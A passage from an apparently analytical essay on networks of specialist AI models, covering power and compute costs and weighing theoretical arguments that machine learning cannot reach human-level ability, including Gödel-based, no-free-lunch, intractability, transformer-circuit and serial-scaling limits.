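Most of these ceilings apply to a single large training run, which a network of specialists doesn't need. If two sites train one 27-billion-parameter model together, each must receive about 54 gigabytes from the other after every batch, at 16 bits per parameter, whereas sites that adapt separate specialists exchange nothing. Adapting one specialist on 15 billion tokens would take a single server with eight H100s about nine days, so a hospital could do it. Only the shared model that the specialists start from needs a large site, and 10,000 H100s could train it in a week on about 17 megawatts.

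Inference, the computing needed to run the network, is also easy to spread across many locations. Epoch AI considers it naturally suited to this, and estimates that inference, training and experiments each use about a third of AI's power. Specialists exchange short messages, so it matters little if the chemistry specialist is in Norway and the patent-law specialist is in Ohio.

Running many separate specialists can take far more power than running copies of one model. An H100 chip and its share of cooling and other equipment use up to 1,700 watts. Serving 1,000 conversations with 1,000 separate specialists would take 0.7 to 2.3 megawatts, or 700 to 2,300 watts per conversation. Copies of one model would take 9 to 27 watts per conversation, close to the 20 watts a human brain uses. Serving 10 million people with specialists this inefficiently would take 7 to 23 gigawatts, compared with a little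 over 10 gigawatts for all the world's AI chips in early 2026. Popular specialists would avoid most of this extra power use by serving many users in each batch, but rarely used ones couldn't.

Dettmers sees a similar weakness in large models, which run efficiently only when they have enough users to keep many chips busy. He thinks better software could give a model of about 300 billion parameters the same efficiency on a smaller scale. That would help the rarely used systems in a network, although they would still take up memory.

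Diminishing returns are less of a problem for breadth than for depth. Doubling the number of fields a network covers roughly doubles the computing needed to adapt its specialists and the space needed to store them, while halving the error in one field could take 16, 500 or a million times as much computing. Dettmers similarly says that switching to independent problems avoids diminishing returns for a while, and that AI may fill gaps in capability without extending the frontier. A network meant to cover existing knowledge mostly needs to fill gaps. The orchestrator is the exception, because it has to recognise what a difficult question requires. That probably takes a strong general model, and improving that model is subject to all the limits on large training runs.

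## Limits set by the theory of computation

Engineers can ease limits on power, memory and money, but they couldn't overcome a mathematical proof that machines can't do what people do. Several researchers claim to have such a proof. Most of them draw on the theory of computation, which studies what problems computers can solve and how quickly the work grows as the problems get larger.

### What a proof would have to show

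Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts the sceptics' arguments into five claims about human-level language:

- No computer program can produce it, however long the program runs.
- A program could produce it, but only in an infeasible amount of time.
- A fast enough program exists, but nobody could find it by learning from a feasible amount of data.
- Language models are too limited a type of program to produce it.
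- Human language is not a computation at all.

Many well-known arguments turn out to be claims about learning, he finds, even when they sound stronger.

To prove any of these claims, a sceptic has to define "human-level" exactly, which is very difficult. The proof also has to cover the problems that actually occur, because a task can be easy in most cases even if its hardest cases are infeasible. Finally, an argument that would also rule out human experts must contain a mistake, because people already hold the knowledge that a network of specialists is meant to cover.

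Guerzhoy makes a similar point about evolution. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows at most as a power of the problem's size, such as *n*² or *n*³. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. Most researchers believe that some problems in NP are not in P, though nobody has proved it, and many arguments about AI depend on this belief. Physical processes on Earth produced people, so if producing such organisms is computationally infeasible, either the belief is false or something extraordinarily unlikely happened. This doesn't show that developers can succeed by training models on text, because evolution worked differently and took billions of years.

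### Claims about minds and complex systems

The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that no machine could match a human mind, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument. It relies on a 1931 theorem by Kurt Gödel, who showed how to construct, for any consistent set of formal rules that can express ordinary arithmetic, a statement, G, that is true but that the rules can't prove. Lucas and Penrose argued that a human mathematician can see that G is true, so the mathematician's mind can't be following those rules, or any others. The standard reply is that the mathematician has proved only that if the rules are consistent, G is true, and a machine following the rules can prove that too. To prove G itself, the mathematician would have to know that the rules are consistent, which nobody seems able to know about rules complicated enough to describe a human mind. People also contradict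 themselves, and Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems.

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that AGI is mathematically impossible because human beings are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture. They emphasise environments that are open-ended and non-ergodic, meaning roughly that past averages are a poor guide to the future. They also dismiss rising benchmark scores, because models may have seen the questions in training and some tests are badly made.

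Doctors can't predict exactly how a patient's body will behave, but they practise medicine with rough models that are right often enough to be useful. To rule out a specialist AI system in medicine, an argument from the theory of computation would have to show that the system needs better models than doctors have. The criticism of benchmarks is partly fair, since Humanity's Last Exam contained errors, but it doesn't apply to a new mathematical proof that a computer can check step by step.

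### The no-free-lunch theorem

In 1996 David Wolpert showed that if every possible pattern is equally likely, all learning methods do equally well on average on cases they haven't seen. This result later became known as the no-free-lunch theorem.

Suppose three yes-or-no features, such as red berries, determine whether a plant is poisonous. These features have eight possible combinations. A learner sees the right answer for six of them and has to guess the other two, which leaves four possible pairs of answers. If all four pairs are equally likely, every method gets one of the two guesses right on average, even a method that always guesses the opposite of what the evidence suggests.

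With 20 features there are about a million combinations and 2^1,048,576 possible lists of answers. Almost all of these lists are random noise. Fewer than one in 2^1,000,000 is regular enough for a 10,000-bit program to reproduce. The theorem gives every list the same weight, but regular lists are more likely for real plants because related species often contain the same poisons. If the answers for real plants were mostly noise, botanists couldn't learn to predict them either.

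Learning methods succeed when their built-in assumptions, or inductive biases, suit the data. For example, some image-recognition networks assume that neighbouring pixels are related and that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in a picture. These assumptions work well for photographs but would be useless for random dots. As Guerzhoy (2024) explains in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the theorem allows a good model for any particular pattern that a computer can produce.

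The no-free-lunch theorem implies that no single method can be best at everything, but it doesn't establish that specialists are better than one general system. It doesn't show that patent law and chemistry require conflicting assumptions, and it applies to specialists too, which do no better than chance when averaged over all possible patterns.

### The claim that learning from people is intractable

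van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offer a formal proof about learning. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data on human behaviour and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She can draw as many examples as she likes, each consisting of a situation *s* and something a person did in it. With a reasonable chance of success, she has to find a program *A*, no larger than a fixed size *K*, for which

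Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

Here *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, *B*ₛ contains those a person might show in situation *s*, and *n* is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. The margin ε(*n*) can be as small as 1/*n* or 1/*n*². If a person might show 2 of 10 possible behaviours, choosing at random is right 20% of the time. If *n* is 1,000 and the margin is 1/*n*, the program has to be right only 20.1% of the time.

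The proof that even this is infeasible works by contradiction:

1. In an older problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, someone supplies inputs with yes-or-no answers. They promise that either a small, fast program predicts every answer, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that finding out which is true is intractable, under standard assumptions.
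2. Suppose Dr Ingenia has a fast learning method. She can run it on these examples, treating the inputs as situations and the answers as behaviours.
3. She tests the resulting program on new examples, repeats the process several times and keeps the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program exists. If not, there almost certainly isn't one.
5. She has now solved Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which Hirahara's result rules out, so her learning method can't exist.

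"Intractable" means that the time or data needed soon becomes astronomical as situations get more complex. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that only appears human-like. They argue that the same result rules out building a mind piece by piece, because if developers could feasibly build the parts and join them, they could feasibly build the whole. So even if developers could build every specialist, they couldn't feasibly join them into a human-like system.

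Guerzhoy says the mistake is in the second step. Dr Ingenia's method has to work on human behaviour, but the proof runs it on examples that may look nothing like it. A method could learn well from people and still fail on those examples. The proof therefore rules out only a method that can learn *every* pattern from which a computer can efficiently draw examples. Researchers have known since the 1980s that some patterns of this kind are unlearnable.

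He shows the problem by replacing human behaviour in the proof with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Every step still works, so the proof would imply that learning to label those photographs is intractable, although neural networks have done it well since 2012. The same proof would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij considers it important that the patterns are not completely arbitrary, because a computer must be able to generate examples of them quickly. That restriction still allows cryptographic hash functions, which scramble their input so that the output looks random. People can calculate hash functions with pen and paper, so a defender of the proof could argue that human behaviour includes such patterns. But people who do so write down intermediate steps, which make the pattern much easier to learn.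 The training data may even contain a program for the whole calculation.

This is a convincing objection to the proof, but it doesn't establish that human abilities are learnable, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that it does. A repaired proof would need to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that no learning method has suitable inductive biases. Van Rooij and Guest still hold to their conclusion, citing the 2024 paper in a 2026 article, *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, which again calls AI systems decoys. In Radboud University's *De sociale psychologie onderzoekt zichzelf, en nu wél goed*, van Rooij warns psychologists not to rely on AI "as if it's a cheat code".

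### Hard in the worst case, manageable in practice

Dr Ingenia's problem is an example of worst-case analysis, which measures a task by its hardest instances. The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that such results do little to show how capable AI can become. The argument that complexity will keep AI weak leaves out extra hardware, large differences in speed between methods of the same theoretical complexity, and how much a small advantage in intelligence can matter in competition. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* adds that complexity results mostly describe fully general solutions as problems grow without limit.

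The travelling salesperson problem shows the difference. A salesperson wants the shortest route that visits *n* cities and returns home. There are (*n* − 1)!/2 possible routes, or about 6 × 10¹⁶ for 20 cities. An exact method from 1962 avoids comparing them all and takes roughly *n*² × 2ⁿ steps. For 20 cities that is about 400 million steps, which a modern computer can do in less than a second. The number of steps still more than doubles with each extra city. Yet in 2006 researchers found a route through 85,900 points in a microchip layout and proved it was the shortest, by exploiting the structure of that problem. A delivery company would be satisfied with a route 2% longer than the best, and computers can usually find one quickly.

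In a LessWrong discussion of Gwern's essay *Complexity no bar to AI*, one reader suggests that the average difficulty of finding an approximate answer is a better guide than the worst-case difficulty of finding an exact one. The computer scientist Sanjeev Arora makes a related point in SciLogs' *When the Stochastic Parrot Spoke for Itself… and Flew Away*. Theory rules out a machine that can settle every mathematical question, but a superhuman mathematician only has to prove more than people have proved.

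Some tasks require an exact solution. An encryption key that is 98% correct doesn't open the file, and one wrong step can invalidate a proof. These tasks can remain too hard for AI, but human experts face the same difficulty.

### What a model can compute before it writes

Other results concern the design of current language models, nearly all of which are transformers. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so a model with 100 layers uses all 100 for each token, whether the question is long or short.

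Imagine five cups in a row, with a coin under one of them. Someone reads out a list of swaps, such as "first and fourth", and asks where the coin ends up. A person follows the coin one swap at a time. A transformer that answers immediately has to process the whole list in its fixed number of layers.

Theorists describe this limit with a class of problems called TC⁰, which contains the problems a circuit can solve if its depth stays constant and its width grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. The circuit's gates can perform simple logic or output the value that most of their inputs have. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer of limited numerical precision can't compute anything outside TC⁰ in one pass, as Liu, Preechakul and colleagues explain in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025). If a widely held conjecture is true, tracking the contents of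 five cups through any number of swaps is outside TC⁰.

This matters less for short lists. Each layer could in principle combine neighbouring pairs of swaps, halving the list, so ten suitable layers could handle 1,024 swaps. The theorem guarantees only that any fixed number of layers fails on a long enough list.

A model can avoid the limit by writing down the position of the coin after each swap. To write the next line, it needs only the previous line and the next swap, however long the list is. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2024 that the benefit depends on how many tokens the model writes. If the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can track the coin. If it can grow as any power of the length, the model can solve every problem in P. These results depend on some technical assumptions.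 They show that suitable parameters exist, but training may not find them.

### Whether language models can perform and check complex tasks

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, claim that language models, and agents based on them, inevitably fail on tasks above a certain complexity. A model that reads *N* tokens, each represented by *d* numbers, performs roughly *N*² × *d* operations. They argue that the model can't correctly do a task that needs more operations than that. They state a theorem that a model will "unavoidably hallucinate" on a task whose work grows as *n*³ or faster, where *n* is a quantity smaller than *N*. For the proof, they cite a 1965 theorem that some problems can be solved with more time but not with less.

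Their own measurement shows that the formula is a poor guide to ordinary questions. A version of Meta's Llama model with 3 billion parameters performed 109 billion operations on a 17-token prompt. The model represents each token with 3,072 numbers, so the formula, *N*² × *d*, gives only about 900,000 operations, which is roughly 120,000 times too low. It leaves out multiplication by the parameters, which accounts for most of the operations. A task that takes *n*³ steps needs only 4,096 operations when *n* is 16, far fewer than the model performs.

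The argument also covers only one pass through the model, but a model makes another pass for each token it writes. Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape the limit, first because each pass still has the same limited complexity. But Merrill and Sabharwal's result shows that many simple passes can add up to a complex calculation. Their second reason is that models can't write enough tokens, which is a practical constraint. Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 tables of numbers in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. At one token each and 50 tokens a second, writing them out would take 231 days. However, an agent can write a few lines of code and have a computer do the multiplication in well under a second.

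They also argue that one agent can't check another's work if the task is too complex, since checking is often at least as hard as doing the task. That would be a serious problem for a network, because its orchestrator has to judge what the specialists report. But checking can be much easier. To test a claimed product of two tables, a computer can multiply a random list of zeros and ones by the second table and then the first, and compare the result with the same list multiplied by the claimed product. A wrong answer passes each test at most half the time, so it passes 20 tests less than once in a million. For tables of 1,000 by 1,000, the 20 tests take about 60 million multiplications, while recomputing the product by the usual method takes a billion.

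Sikka and Sikka point out that checking an answer is sometimes hard. Measuring a salesperson's route is easy, but confirming that no shorter route exists can be very difficult. They also accept that several language models together can do more than one, and cite Minsky's *The Society of Mind* in support. How much more they can do depends on whether the models can work at the same time.

### Problems that more processors don't shorten

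The swaps are easy to share out. With 1,024 swaps and 32 agents, each agent takes 32 consecutive swaps and works out where those swaps would move each of the five cups, without needing to know where the coin was when its section began. The agents then combine their results in pairs, which takes five more rounds. The group finishes in about 37 steps instead of 1,024.

Problems like this belong to a class called NC. A problem is in NC if parallel processors can solve it in a time that grows only as a power of the logarithm of its size, and the number of processors needed grows only as a power of its size. Every problem in NC is also in P, the class of problems that one processor can solve in reasonable time. Most computer scientists believe that P also contains inherently sequential problems, which are outside NC and which large numbers of processors can't speed up in the same way, but nobody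 has proved that they exist.

One likely example is a game called Rule 110. It starts with a row of zeros and ones and produces each new row from the one before. A zero becomes a one if the cell to its right is a one. A one stays a one unless both its neighbours are ones. Starting from a single one, the first rows are:

| Row | Cells |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 1 |
| 1 | 0 0 0 0 1 1 |
| 2 | 0 0 0 1 1 1 |
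| 3 | 0 0 1 1 0 1 |
| 4 | 0 1 1 1 1 1 |
| 5 | 1 1 0 0 0 1 |

Suppose the rows have 1,000 cells and we want row 1,000. One processor needs a million steps to fill in all the cells. A thousand processors can fill in a whole row at once and finish in 1,000 steps. A million processors still need about 1,000 steps, because none of them can start on row 501 without row 500. The swaps have a short summary that applies regardless of what came before them, but no such summary is known for 500 rows of Rule 110.

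Extra hardware can provide a small shortcut. A cell's value ten rows later depends on 21 cells, so a table with 2²¹, or about 2 million, entries would let the processors jump ten rows at a time. Jumping 20 rows would take a table with about 2 trillion entries, because the table's size grows exponentially with the number of rows skipped.

Rule 110 is also P-complete, which means a computer can efficiently translate any problem in P into a question about Rule 110. A fast parallel method for Rule 110 would therefore provide one for every problem in P. Computing the output of a network of logic gates is P-complete too, because each gate may have to wait for the gates before it.

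### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Liu and colleagues argue that many problems that matter for AI are of this sort, and that progress on them requires longer chains of computation as well as more parallel hardware. Their examples include physical simulation, planning a series of decisions and answering mathematical questions. They define parallel problems as those in the class TC, which contains the same problems as NC.

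The theory is clearest for physics. Idealised billiard balls can imitate any computer, so a method that predicted every arrangement of colliding balls without following the collisions would be a shortcut for all computation. Weather forecasters face a similar constraint because they have to calculate each moment before the next, even though they divide the atmosphere among thousands of processors.

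The experimental evidence comes from other researchers. On four mathematics benchmarks, a model that reasoned for longer did better than a vote among several shorter attempts that used the same total number of tokens. In a simulated humanoid robot movement task, a network with 8 layers of width 256 did better than one with 4 layers of width 4,096. These results support the hypothesis, but voting is a weak way to use many agents. In the game LP85 and the search for quantum materials, agents that built on each other's discoveries did far better than agents working alone.

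Liu and colleagues also proved a limit for diffusion models, which start from random noise and refine it over many steps. Some developers use these models to write many tokens at once. If the underlying network can solve only problems in TC⁰, adding refinement steps doesn't let the model solve problems outside TC⁰, under certain assumptions about training and the size of the answer. A model that writes quickly in parallel may therefore lose the ability to solve the harder problems that written reasoning makes possible.

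They acknowledge that their results concern the worst case. A parallel method may still solve most instances that occur in practice, or find a good enough approximation. For example, they classify school arithmetic as inherently sequential because the general problem allows a chain of any number of steps, but a real question might have eight, which a model can write out in seconds.

The limit matters when the chain of dependent steps is very long. At 50 tokens a second, an agent writes about 16 million tokens in 88 hours, the length of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run. If a proof had required a chain longer than 16 million tokens, 10,000 agents wouldn't have finished it in time, and adding more wouldn't have helped. Only faster agents or a shorter argument would have.

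*Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025) supports the hypothesis and suggests that some abilities may require models that work sequentially, such as repeatedly improving a program and fixing its bugs, where each change depends on the results of the last. The paper also describes a practical obstacle, which is that current AI chips suit work that divides into many simultaneous parts, and long sequential calculations are close to the worst case for them. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend investing in faster sequential processors that move data with less delay.

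### What communicating agents can compute

*Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2025) applies this kind of analysis to teams of transformers that divide a long input between them. It measures a team by its depth, which is the number of steps that have to happen one after another, and by how much its members communicate. Three outcomes are possible as the team grows:

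- Depth and communication both stay constant. If agents search separate parts of an archive for one name, only the agent that finds it has to report.
- Depth falls, but communication rises. The 32 agents following the cups finish sooner because they exchange summaries.
- Communication rises and depth doesn't fall. This can happen when each fact determines which fact to look up next, and the facts are spread among the agents.

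The paper also proves that agents can't reduce depth without communicating more. If a team can solve a task with a constant amount of communication, however long the input is, a single agent can solve it with constant depth too.

In the last of the three cases, a team can still read more text than one agent could hold, but it doesn't reach the answer sooner. Tran and Kiela's questions from MuSiQue are of this kind, with four facts in a chain. The theory fits their finding that dividing such questions didn't help, but it can't explain the lower accuracy, because chains of four are too short.

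A network of specialists often has to work in sequence. In the patent dispute, the legal and chemical steps have to follow one another, and adding specialists doesn't make that faster. More specialists do let the network answer questions in more fields, and it can work on separate questions at the same time. A limit on parallel speed therefore restricts a swarm working on one long problem much more than a network that has to cover many subjects.

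Small specialists may be faster than large ones on sequential work. A chip rereads the parameters for every token, so a specialist with 27 billion parameters, at one byte each, can generate at most about 124 tokens a second on one H100. One with 500 million parameters could in theory generate about 6,700, although other delays would lower that figure. If the smaller specialist can do each step correctly, it could finish the same chain of steps up to about 50 times as fast.
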